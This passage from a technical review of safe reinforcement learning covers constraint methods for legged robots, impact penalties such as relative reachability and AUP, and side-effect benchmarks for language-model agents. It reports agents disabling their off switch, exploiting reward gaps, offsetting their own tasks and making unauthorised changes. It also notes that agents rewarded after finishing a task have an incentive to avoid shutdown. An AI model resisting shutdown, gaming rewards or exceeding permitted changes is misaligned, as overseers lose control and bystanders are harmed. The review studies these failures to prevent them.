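### Weights that depend on how close the limit is

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's own method, Reward-Oriented Gains via Embodied Regulation (ROGER), raises the penalty weights before the robot reaches a limit. The total reward is

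R = λ₀R₀ − λ₁R₁ − λ₂R₂ − …

where R₀ is the reward for the task and each of the other terms measures a harm. Let xᵢ be the estimated size of harm i divided by its limit, so that xᵢ is 1 at the limit. The weights are

Δ = min(x₁² + x₂² + …, 1)

λ₀ = 1 − Δ

λᵢ = Δxᵢ²/(x₁² + x₂² + …)

Suppose a robot may tilt up to 0.2 radians sideways and 0.2 forwards or backwards, and its estimated tilts are 0.12 and 0.06. Then x₁ is 0.6, x₂ is 0.3 and Δ is 0.45. Speed gets a weight of 0.55, sideways tilt 0.36 and forward tilt 0.09. If either tilt reaches 0.2 radians, Δ is 1 and speed gets a weight of 0. The tilt estimates include a margin of three standard deviations to allow for random variation in the robot's trial movements.

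Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong compared ROGER with other methods in simulation on the 60-kilogram Unitree B1, the same robot used for the tuned fixed penalty result. Each training run lasted 500 episodes, and they repeated it at least ten times per method.

| Method | Tilt violations during training | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned fixed penalty | 3 in 25,000 steps | about 0.3 |
| Switching (CRPO) | 0 in 25,000 steps | about 0.3 |
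| ROGER | 1 in 50,000 steps | 0.6 |

A primal-dual method did clearly worse, with tilts of around 20 degrees and an estimated violation probability of 0.02. The violation counts in the table are too small to rank the other three methods by safety. A well-chosen fixed penalty was about as safe as the adaptive methods, so the case for ROGER rests on its higher speed and on avoiding the search for a weight. (The paper calls its speed 50 percent greater than the others', but 0.6 is twice 0.3.)

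ROGER also trained the physical robot from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each. The robot never fell, kept its tilt under about 10 degrees, and was walking at 0.3 metres per second after about 40 minutes. These results depend partly on the task. The robot could walk fast while staying upright, so it could keep its tilt penalties near zero without giving up much speed. A hopping robot can't bring its torque to zero in the same way, and it is much less stable. In simulation, ROGER helped a one-legged hopper travel further with less torque but couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't fall.

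### Cutting off future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, enforce limits by taking away future reward. The name stands for "constraints as terminations", though the robot doesn't actually stop. When it breaks a limit, the training program multiplies the reward for that step and all later ones by 1 − δ, as if the episode had ended with probability δ. For a single limit,

δ = p × min(c/c_max, 1)

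where c is the excess over the limit, c_max is a running estimate of the largest recent excess, and p is the highest probability the designer allows. Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the largest recent excess is 1 and p is 0.25. A torque of 3.5 then gives a δ of 0.125. If the robot could have earned 40 more points in the episode, it loses 5 of them. As the robot improves, c_max shrinks, so the same excess becomes more expensive.

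When the robot breaks several limits at once, only the largest δ counts, so while one limit is badly broken, breaking another less badly has no further effect. This rule also makes it easy to add limits, and Chane-Sane and colleagues used more than 60 on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. (Huang and colleagues found that training became less stable as they added limits, and kept to two.)

In simulation, Solo-12 exceeded its torque limit 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a controller trained with a fixed-weight penalty on violations, which also earned less reward. But when Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for every limit, the robot learned nothing. This was the bootstrap problem again, because an untrained controller always breaks some limit and so every controller earned zero reward. The researchers therefore used p = 1 only for collisions and hard footfalls. For the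 other limits, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

### A walking robot with an arm on simulated lunar ground

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, by Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues, applies the same method to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, under one sixth of Earth's gravity. One controller moves the legs and arm together to bring the end of the arm to a target. On easy ground, the average error was 3.22 centimetres in position and 6.83 degrees in orientation. On 30-degree crater slopes, the position error grew to about 13 centimetres.

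The researchers also trained a controller without the soft limits (those with p below 1). The table gives the percentage of time each controller spent beyond a limit, averaged over 5,000 simulated robots.

| Limit | With soft limits | Without soft limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006 | 13.92 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 4.89 |
| Distance of joints from normal pose | 6.45 | 38.60 |
| Speed of the body | 11.58 | 22.66 |
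| Feet slipping | 2.52 | 4.27 |

The comparison controller still had hard limits on falls, heavy footfalls and contact with anything but the feet. The controller with all the limits never broke a hard one in these tests. Its worst result was on body speed, because of how the designers set the task. The robot was limited to 0.25 metres per second and had 10 seconds to reach targets up to 2.5 metres ahead, so it could reach the furthest ones within the limit only by travelling at full speed the whole way. It sometimes went faster, which a soft limit discourages but does not forbid.

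The study also identifies a problem with combining terminations and penalties. The method multiplies the whole reward by 1 − δ, which shrinks penalties as well as task points. Suppose a robot earns 0.2 points for its task on one step and loses 0.5 for energy use, for a total of −0.3. If it also breaks a hard limit, δ is 1 and its reward for that step is 0, so breaking the limit gains it 0.3 points. As with a robot that falls to escape its penalties, the gain grows with the number of steps left.

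Chane-Sane and colleagues had avoided rewarding robots for breaking limits by assuming that rewards are never negative. But most reward tables for legged robots contain penalties, and a designer who adds terminations to one of them can easily miss this assumption. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing penalties with exponential rewards, so that breaking a limit can only lose points. They derive the problem from the formula and don't test how often a robot trained with ordinary penalties would exploit it.

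### Protective layers and restricted ranges

All these methods influence what the controller learns, but none stops a particular command from reaching the motors. Wahby and Hamann describe a protective layer that can do this. It is a program between the controller and the hardware that monitors the sensors and motor commands and stops the robot when a command looks too risky. Unlike a penalty, it works from the first trial.

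Wahby and Hamann decided against adding a layer that enforces hard limits to their parking robot, the LegoBot, because such a layer needs reliable sensors that cover the robot's surroundings. The LegoBot's four distance sensors each measured across 15 degrees, so together they covered about a sixth of its surroundings. They often gave badly wrong readings when they faced a smooth wall at a shallow angle. Reading all four took 0.06 seconds, during which the robot travelled 1.2 centimetres. The task also required the robot to get close to obstacles, so a cautious layer would have interrupted good parking as well as crashes.

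A protective layer can also distort the score. QuadraTot's servos shut down automatically, which made its scores erratic. If a layer silently corrects bad commands, a controller that issues them may score as well as one that doesn't, and then depend on the layer. The designer can prevent this by logging every intervention and subtracting a small penalty for each.

Restricting what the controller can command is simpler than adding a penalty. Solo-12's controller outputs a target angle for each joint, and a lower-level program applies 4 newton-metres of torque for each radian between the target and the actual angle. If the joint isn't moving, a target more than 0.75 radians away produces a torque above the limit of 3 newton-metres. Clipping the target to within 0.75 radians of the actual angle keeps a stationary joint within the limit for any controller the optimiser finds.

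However, a controller can still rest at the edge of a restricted range. Narrowing the range of the waist on Bora's humanoid would only have changed where the waist rested. The range should therefore end well short of the mechanical stop.

### Limits that exclude good controllers

Wahby and Hamann object to another simple restriction, a cap on acceleration, because it rules out potentially efficient solutions along with the dangerous ones. Chane-Sane and colleagues measured an effect of this kind on a physical Solo-12 robot. They normally enforced style limits, such as keeping the body within 0.1 radians of level, only on flat ground. When they enforced these limits on all terrain during training, the robot's average success on stairs, a slope and a high platform fell from 79.4 to 34.4 percent. On the platform alone it fell from 77.5 to 17.5 percent, because the robot can't climb onto something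 as high as its own body while staying level.

The extra limits also made the robot less safe in another way, because it exceeded its torque limit 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for the controller that could tilt on rough ground. Before adding a limit, a designer should therefore check that the robot can do its task within that limit in every situation it will meet, and afterwards check whether other harms have increased.

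### Harms without a limit

Like a penalty, a limit can only cover a quantity that someone has named and that the training program can measure. When Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues removed the limit on how far the leg joints could stray from their normal pose, the share of time spent beyond it rose from 6.45 to 52.91 percent. The other limits stayed in force, and the robot kept to most of them about as well as before. This independence lets a designer change one limit without retuning the rest, but it also means that limits on torque, speed and slipping give little protection against a harm that has no limit of its own.

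A limit on a quantity may cover it only partly. The lunar study reports how long the robot spent beyond each limit but not how far beyond it went, so its results don't distinguish a slight excess from a dangerous one that lasts equally long. Its limit on foot impacts protects the robot's legs and keeps it from bouncing off the ground in low gravity, but would still let the robot crush a scientific instrument by stepping on it gently.

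## Penalising side effects that nobody listed

Impact penalties are an attempt to cover harms that nobody has listed, such as a robot gently crushing an instrument. Instead of naming each harm, the designer takes points off the score for changing the world at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, break this kind of penalty down into two choices. The designer chooses a baseline, which is the state of the world that counts as undisturbed, and a deviation measure, which gives a number for how far the actual state is from it. At each step the agent receives

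r − λ d(s; s′)

where r is the ordinary reward, s the actual state, s′ the baseline state, d the deviation between them and λ the penalty weight.

They prefer a penalty to a hard limit because some tasks need irreversible changes. A rule against such changes would protect a vase, but it would also stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs for an omelette. With a penalty, the designer can look for a weight that makes the penalty for breaking the vase larger than the gain from saving a few steps, but keeps the penalty for breaking the eggs smaller than the reward for the omelette.

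### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works as long as only the agent changes the world. To show what can happen otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and can get there just as fast without touching the dish. But once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't bring it back, so it may lose points for a change it didn't cause. Under two of the three deviation measures they tried, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time, so the penalty itself led the agent to deprive the person of the meal.

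The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent loses no points by allowing it. A different problem appears in a second grid world, where the belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so after the rescue the agent loses points for every step the vase stays whole. The agent learned to take the vase off the belt, collect the 50 points and put the vase back, which researchers call offsetting.

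*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase. After that, the baseline also includes the rescued vase, so putting it back doesn't reduce the penalty.

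However, comparing over one step misses delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to simulate both worlds forward with the agent idle and compare what happens. This requires a model of the world, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where it still fails. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. If the penalty is 10 points and the extra step to close the door loses 1 more, the agent loses 10 points by leaving the door open and at least 11 by closing it, so it leaves the door open.

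Doing nothing can also be dangerous. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) give the example of an agent driving a car, which might conclude that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel. Krakovna and her co-authors described a related problem in 2018. On a winding road, the car would soon crash if the agent did nothing, so an agent judged against that baseline isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Legged robots have the same difficulty, since they usually fall if their motors are switched off mid-stride.

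| Baseline | Compares the world with | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were at the start | Blocking changes made by others |
| Inaction | How things would be if the agent had never acted | Undoing the benefit of the task |
| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if the agent had skipped its last step | Leaving delayed harm uncorrected, or idling when safety requires action |

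### Measuring the deviation

One natural measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all controllers. The discount factor γ_r is at most 1. At 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. At 1, only the chance of ever getting there matters. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(s; s′).

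This measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. It fails in the gridworld where Leike and colleagues' agent had to push a box out of its way. Even the careful push can't be undone exactly, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both pushes therefore get the same penalty, and the agent takes the shorter route and leaves the box in the corner.

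Relative reachability is sensitive to the size of the change. It is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x in S. Pushing the box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it receives a larger penalty than the careful push.

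The table shows what the agents learned with the discounted versions of both measures.

| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Left alone | Rescued | Pushed into corner |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | Taken from the person | Rescued | Pushed carefully |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Left alone | Put back on belt | Pushed into corner |
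| Inaction | Relative reachability | Left alone | Put back on belt | Pushed carefully |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Left alone | Rescued | Pushed into corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Left alone | Rescued | Pushed carefully |

The researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each combination and kept the one that did best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. The failures are strong evidence against those combinations because none of the eight weights prevented them. The successes are weaker evidence because a designer who hasn't listed a harm has no such measure for choosing a weight. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

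### A vase, a short route and a longer one

Suppose a robot can stand in any of ten cells, and a vase between two of them is either whole or broken, giving 20 states. The robot loses 1 point per step. A short route to its goal takes four steps and breaks the vase on the second, while a longer route takes six steps and leaves the vase whole. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ_r is 1, rewards are undiscounted, and the robot can keep moving after it reaches the goal.

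While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 20 states, since it can still break the vase. Once it breaks the vase, it can reach only the 10 states in which the vase is broken. Relative reachability is therefore 10/20, or 0.5.

With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalised once for breaking the vase. The short route scores −4 − 0.5λ and the longer one scores −6, so the robot takes the longer route when λ is above 4. With either of the other two baselines, it is penalised on the step that breaks the vase and on every later step. The short route then scores −4 − 1.5λ, and the robot switches to the longer route above λ = 1.33. At λ = 2, the robot therefore breaks the vase under the stepwise baseline but not under the other two.

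The measure gives less sensible results when there are several vases. Each breakage halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the penalty is 0.5λ for the first vase, 0.25λ for the second and 0.125λ for the third. At λ = 5, the robot would walk two extra steps to save the first vase, because breaking it loses 2.5 points. If its task forces it to break one vase, breaking a second loses only 1.25 points, so it no longer makes the detour. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people. This could correct the imbalance, but somebody would again have to specify what matters.

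### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues start from the observation that the ability to achieve one goal often goes with the ability to achieve others. A robot that breaks factory equipment can then make fewer kinds of product, probably including the one its designers really wanted. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and charges it for changing how well it could pursue them:

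penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)/scale(s)

R is the ordinary reward and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. If breaking the vase lowers those values to 4 and 9, the penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 10 + 10 = 20. At λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 7/20, or about 0.23 points.

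The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grid worlds, normally with 30 randomly generated goals, and found that five goals were enough in the box world. They argue that if the values of different goals were unrelated, it should have taken an enormous number of random goals to find one that protected the box.

The scaling makes it possible to calculate how large the penalty's weight, λ, must be to stop the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which every auxiliary goal is worth zero. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. It never finishes if λ is above 1, and it pushes the box into the corner if λ is very small.

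AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps its ability to pursue every goal, which a penalty on losses alone would not discourage. In Krakovna and her co-authors' 2018 experiments with the inaction baseline, agents with a loss-only version of either measure disabled their off switch, while agents penalised for changes in both directions did not. A version of AUP that compared only single steps still failed an off-switch test, because the shutdown came too late for the comparison to register it. Penalising changes in both directions also means penalising improvements that people might welcome.

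### SafeLife

These worlds have at most a few dozen states and one way to do harm. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test agents in larger, more dynamic ones. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for removing red cells or creating living cells in marked places. It earns nothing for green patterns, which are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

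Wainwright and Eckersley sampled 1,000 states from a run with the agent and 1,000 from a run without it, then calculated how far the average pattern of cells had moved. They did this instead of comparing the final state with a single baseline state because small disturbances can spread unpredictably.

Agents trained without a penalty reduced the damage they caused by 30 to 50 percent early in training, as they stopped wandering and concentrated on their tasks. After that, they got better at the tasks but no safer. Wainwright and Eckersley then subtracted λ points for each cell that differed from its starting value. The table gives average results over 100 levels, with damage as a share of the patterns at risk. Chance produces a yellow score of about 0.1.

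| Task | λ | Task completed | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Creating cells, no spawners | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Creating cells, no spawners | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Removing cells, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Removing cells, with spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Removing cells, with spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
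| Removing cells, with spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer but somewhat worse at its task. With spawners, even a penalty weight of 0.5 made the agent destroy nearly all the yellow patterns while barely protecting the green ones. The penalty counted every new yellow cell as a departure from the starting state, so the agent destroyed the spawners to avoid losing points. This is the same problem as in the sushi example, but in an environment that wasn't designed to demonstrate it. At a weight of 1.5, the agent did almost none of its task and so caused almost no damage.

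Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP on SafeLife with only one auxiliary goal. They let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue that reward and 3.9 million learning the real task, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

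| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, easy | Higher | 28% |
| Removing cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Creating cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Creating cells, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

The result with spawners is the most impressive, because agents with a starting-state penalty usually earned nothing there. In two of the tasks without spawners, the starting-state penalty protected the green cells better than AUP, but its agents earned less. The largest reduction came on the easy task, the only one on which Turner and colleagues had tuned their settings.

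The way the auxiliary goal was generated mattered, even though the goal itself was arbitrary. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a random formula, the method reduced side effects by 48 percent in the levels with spawners and only slightly elsewhere. Using four or eight goals instead of one gave poor results, which surprised the researchers because more goals had helped in the small grid worlds. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving.

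The agents in the main comparison were trained and tested on the same eight levels, so they might have memorised them. In a separate experiment on the easy task, every episode used a new level, and even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than training without a penalty, which makes memorisation less of a concern.

### Rewarding the ability to do a later task

A broken vase matters partly because somebody may want to put flowers in it. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues turn this into a bonus for keeping future tasks possible. In a world without chance events, the simplest version is

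bonus = λ D Σ F(i) γ^(Nᵢ(s))

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state i and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps it would take from the current state s. D is 1 at the end of an episode and 1 − γ before that. All goal states are equally likely, so the designer doesn't have to guess which tasks will come up.

This version makes the agent take the sushi before the person eats it, since eaten sushi can't be used in a future task. The researchers added a second, imaginary agent that does nothing during the current task and then attempts the same future task from its own state, s′. The exponent becomes the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′). Suppose γ is 0.9 and a future task is to carry the sushi to a table three steps away. Under the original bonus, saving the sushi would have added 0.9³, or about 0.73, to that task's term. Under the new one, the term is zero whatever the real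 agent does, because the imaginary agent let the person eat the sushi and can never finish the task. In a world without chance events, the new bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. The last two columns are for puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck on the way.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
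|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no idle agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with idle agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The researchers used the largest weight at which the agent could still do its current task. A designer could choose this weight without knowing which harms to look for, which was not true of the tuning in the 2018 experiments. The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle, and with the network that replaced it, about a third of the harm still occurred.

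Because of the open-door problem, this method returns to the inaction baseline, which makes offsetting possible again. The proposed fix is to keep rewarding the agent for states in which the task is complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh real harm. Many tasks, such as running a factory, are also never complete, and an agent that keeps earning points after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest separating the two kinds of offsetting by cause. The agent could undo its preparations, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of achieving the goal, such as the vase being intact. They show how this could work for tasks with a definite goal but leave other tasks as an open problem.

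### Reading the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses unlisted harms without measuring impact. It treats the reward that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the worlds the designer had in mind. A designer who tests a robot on grass and dirt will not write a penalty for lava, so the missing penalty is no sign that lava is harmless.

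Let w be a set of weights that might represent the designer's real wishes, and let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote down. The method assumes that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

where φ̃ lists the average features of the robot's behaviour in the training world when it follows w̃, such as the number of steps on grass. The product w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be by the designer's real wishes, and β is how competent the method assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w. If the training world contains no lava, changing the weight on lava doesn't change the behaviour there, so the written reward gives no information about that weight.

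The robot then chooses the route with the best worst case. Suppose each step loses 1 point, the direct route has five steps including one on lava, and the detour has eight. The real weight on lava could be −10, 0 or +10. A robot that takes the written reward literally scores the direct route −5 and the detour −8, so it crosses the lava. A robot that averages over the three possibilities does the same. But in the worst case the direct route scores −15 and the detour still scores −8, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

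The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. The method largely kept the robot off the lava, even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the written reward depended on those labels. The method looks for rewards that are weighted sums of the raw readings, and the labels are not a simple sum of those readings. This made it harder to find a reward that matched the robot's training behaviour and to estimate the uncertainty in that reward.

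A robot that avoids unfamiliar things also avoids good ones, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that theirs would avoid a pot of gold. They suggest that it could ask the designer instead. The method also relies on the written reward being right for the training world. If that world contained a vase and the designer forgot to penalise breaking it, the robot will take the missing penalty as evidence that breaking it is fine. Inverse reward design therefore protects against harms that first appear after training, whereas an impact penalty can also cover those that were present from the start.

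### The choices that remain

A designer who uses an impact penalty no longer has to list harms, but has to decide what counts as a state. In the vase example, the state description recorded only whether the vase was whole or broken. Suppose it also recorded which of nine places the robot had pushed the vase to. Breaking the vase would then remove nine tenths of the states instead of half, and with the stepwise baseline the robot would change route at λ = 2.2 instead of 4. If the description left out the vase's condition, no value of λ would make the robot avoid breaking it.

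Adding more detail to the description isn't a general solution, because in a chaotic world almost any action eventually changes almost everything, down to the weather. Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty on all these changes would either stop the agent from acting or be too weak to prevent real harm. They discuss two replies from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein. The first is to use a coarser description that leaves out trivial differences, though some chaotic effects are large enough to show up anyway. The second is to compare the probabilities of outcomes rather than two particular histories. This is more promising, because a slightly different pattern of rain doesn't change the chance of rain. SafeLife already measures damage in roughly this way, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that did so during training.

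An expert could replace the do-nothing baseline with a safe default, such as following the road or coming to a controlled stop. This is probably the best choice for vehicles and legged robots, but someone would have to write a new controller for each kind of machine, which makes the method less general.

Useful work also changes the world, and the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant penalised in proportion to the mass of its waste. One process releases 10 kilograms of oxygen and another releases 2 kilograms of poison, with equal production. Any positive weight on the penalty favours the poison process over the oxygen process, and a large enough weight shuts down the plant. AUP could favour the oxygen process if its auxiliary goals reflected the difference between oxygen and poison, but the designer would then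 have to know that poison was the danger.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the further objection that AUP and the future-task method preserve the agent's own options rather than other people's. A robot that parks a heavy crate in front of a door loses no options, since it can move the crate at any time, but the person behind the door can't get out. The penalty could in principle measure what people can still do, but the designer would then need a model of each person's abilities as well as the robot's.

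The weight λ may also be hard to find. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be narrow. If only weights between 0.92 and 1 give safe and useful behaviour, a designer who lowers λ from 1.1 to 0.9 will go from an idle agent to a harmful one. Smaller steps reduce this risk, and a bad trial in a simulator does no damage. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids the trade-off in theory by ranking a version of the AUP penalty strictly above the task, so that better task performance cannot make up for a larger penalty.

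### From grid worlds to language-model agents

Every experiment so far in this section took place on a grid. The exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states, or 400 pairs in the vase example. Ten objects that can each be in ten places give 10¹⁰ states and 10²⁰ pairs. AUP needs fewer calculations, and its results in SafeLife, which has billions of states, show that it can work beyond toy worlds, but preserving green cells is still much simpler than avoiding side effects with a robot in a kitchen.

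*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline in a penalty that covers only harmful changes, for the same reasons that Turner and colleagues gave. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt AUP to language-model agents. They replace its value functions with scores from other evaluators and adjust λ during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a target. Their penalty measures how differently the evaluators rate an action and a cautious default, so it misses harms that don't affect those ratings.

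Most research on side effects in language-model agents measures the harm without training against it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) makes the same point about risky actions in general, but also mentions a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent finishes a harmless task but does damage along the way, such as by deleting unrelated files.

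*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of permitted changes, and any other change counted as a side effect. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and 12.8 percent of those that met the goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the models should have asked a question first. Without those tasks, the rate for successful runs was 4.1 percent.

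Listing what an agent may change, rather than what it may not, covers harms that nobody foresaw. This is practical for a calendar, where a program can record every change, but much less so for a robot that moves something with every step. The measure also ignores severity, so a stray internal comment counts as much as an email to the wrong customer. When the researchers told three of the models to ask for confirmation, unauthorised changes fell by 52 to 71 percent, and the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

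*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty for a specific harm that the researchers had told the agents to avoid, rather than a general impact penalty. The agents could do each other favours, some of which risked harming a team that wasn't present. The penalty cut the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, while the share of all requested favours that agents granted fell from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. If agents granted risky requests at the same rates, about 34 percent of those requests led to harm before the penalty and 17 percent afterwards. Granting fewer favours would alone have reduced that figure only to 31 percent, so most of the improvement came from doing favours more safely.

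## Testing a trained controller for unscored harm

The office-task benchmark could detect unauthorised changes because it recorded them separately from whether the agent met its goal. Any finished controller needs such a test, whether its designer used penalties, hard limits or a general impact penalty. The controller's own score is a poor measure of harm because training has already raised it, including through any exploitable gap between the score and what the designer wanted. A tester therefore needs measurements that were not used in training, like the separate safety score in SafeLife.

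### Recording what the score left out

For each item on the checklist of omitted quantities, the tester records the peak and the total, then runs a reference controller in the same conditions for comparison. Forty knocks an hour is hard to judge on its own, but it is clearly too many if a simple hand-written controller delivers the same parcels with two an hour.

The log has to cover the whole episode, since some harms leave no trace at the end. A robot that drops a tool and picks it up again, for example, would pass an inspection of the room afterwards. *NFTBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents that handle digital collectibles, compares three ways of grading recorded episodes. Grading only the final state missed 63 failures that checking the full record caught. Comparing the final state with the starting state missed 23 failures in 3,184 episodes. The researchers then planted 1,357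 violations in the records. Checking the full record caught all of them, but comparing the start and end missed 239 of the 254 in which the agent granted a permission and later withdrew it.

Logging catches harms that are brief, gradual or out of sight, but only if somebody has chosen an instrument for them.

### Why a scored measurement stops being independent

Suppose 100 controllers each cause 10 knocks an hour, and the count in any one trial has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. If the optimiser keeps the controller with the lowest count, that count will be about 5 on average, but a new trial of the same controller would give about 10, because it is no gentler than the others.

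Repeating the trial corrects for luck, but if a controller reverses into things its sensors can't register, its collision count will be low however many times the tester runs the trial. To detect those collisions, the tester needs an instrument with different blind spots, such as an overhead camera.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving AI-written code, found this problem in several published results. CodeUltraFeedback used GPT-3.5 both to label its training data and to judge the trained model, and reported weaker effects when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Another method, REAL, was evaluated with the same program-analysis detectors that had supplied its reward.

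Adding a measurement to the score is often right, but the tester then has to replace it with another. The tester also needs a replacement if the designer keeps retraining until a held-back measurement looks good, because the designer is then using it to select controllers by hand. It is worth keeping at least one measurement that nobody looks at until the design is final.

### Watching the behaviour and doubting the score

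A person watching a controller can notice a harm that nobody listed. The tester should watch the highest-scoring episodes, those with the most extreme reading of each logged quantity, and a random sample. Watching catches odd postures, strange routes and broken objects, but it misses heat and wear and is a poor way to find rare events. If a harm occurs in 1 percent of episodes, someone who watches 20 random episodes has an 18 percent chance of seeing it.

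An implausibly high score is another reason to look closely. The tester can compare it with a physical limit, the score of the best hand-written controller, and earlier scores. Checking the physical limit would have exposed Feldt's aircraft brakes, which appeared to stop heavy bombers with almost no force. These comparisons catch faults in simulators and tests, but they miss exploits that bring only a small gain. For example, Bora's humanoid held its waist against the stop and earned only about 7 percent more reward than the corrected version.

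### Changing the conditions between trials

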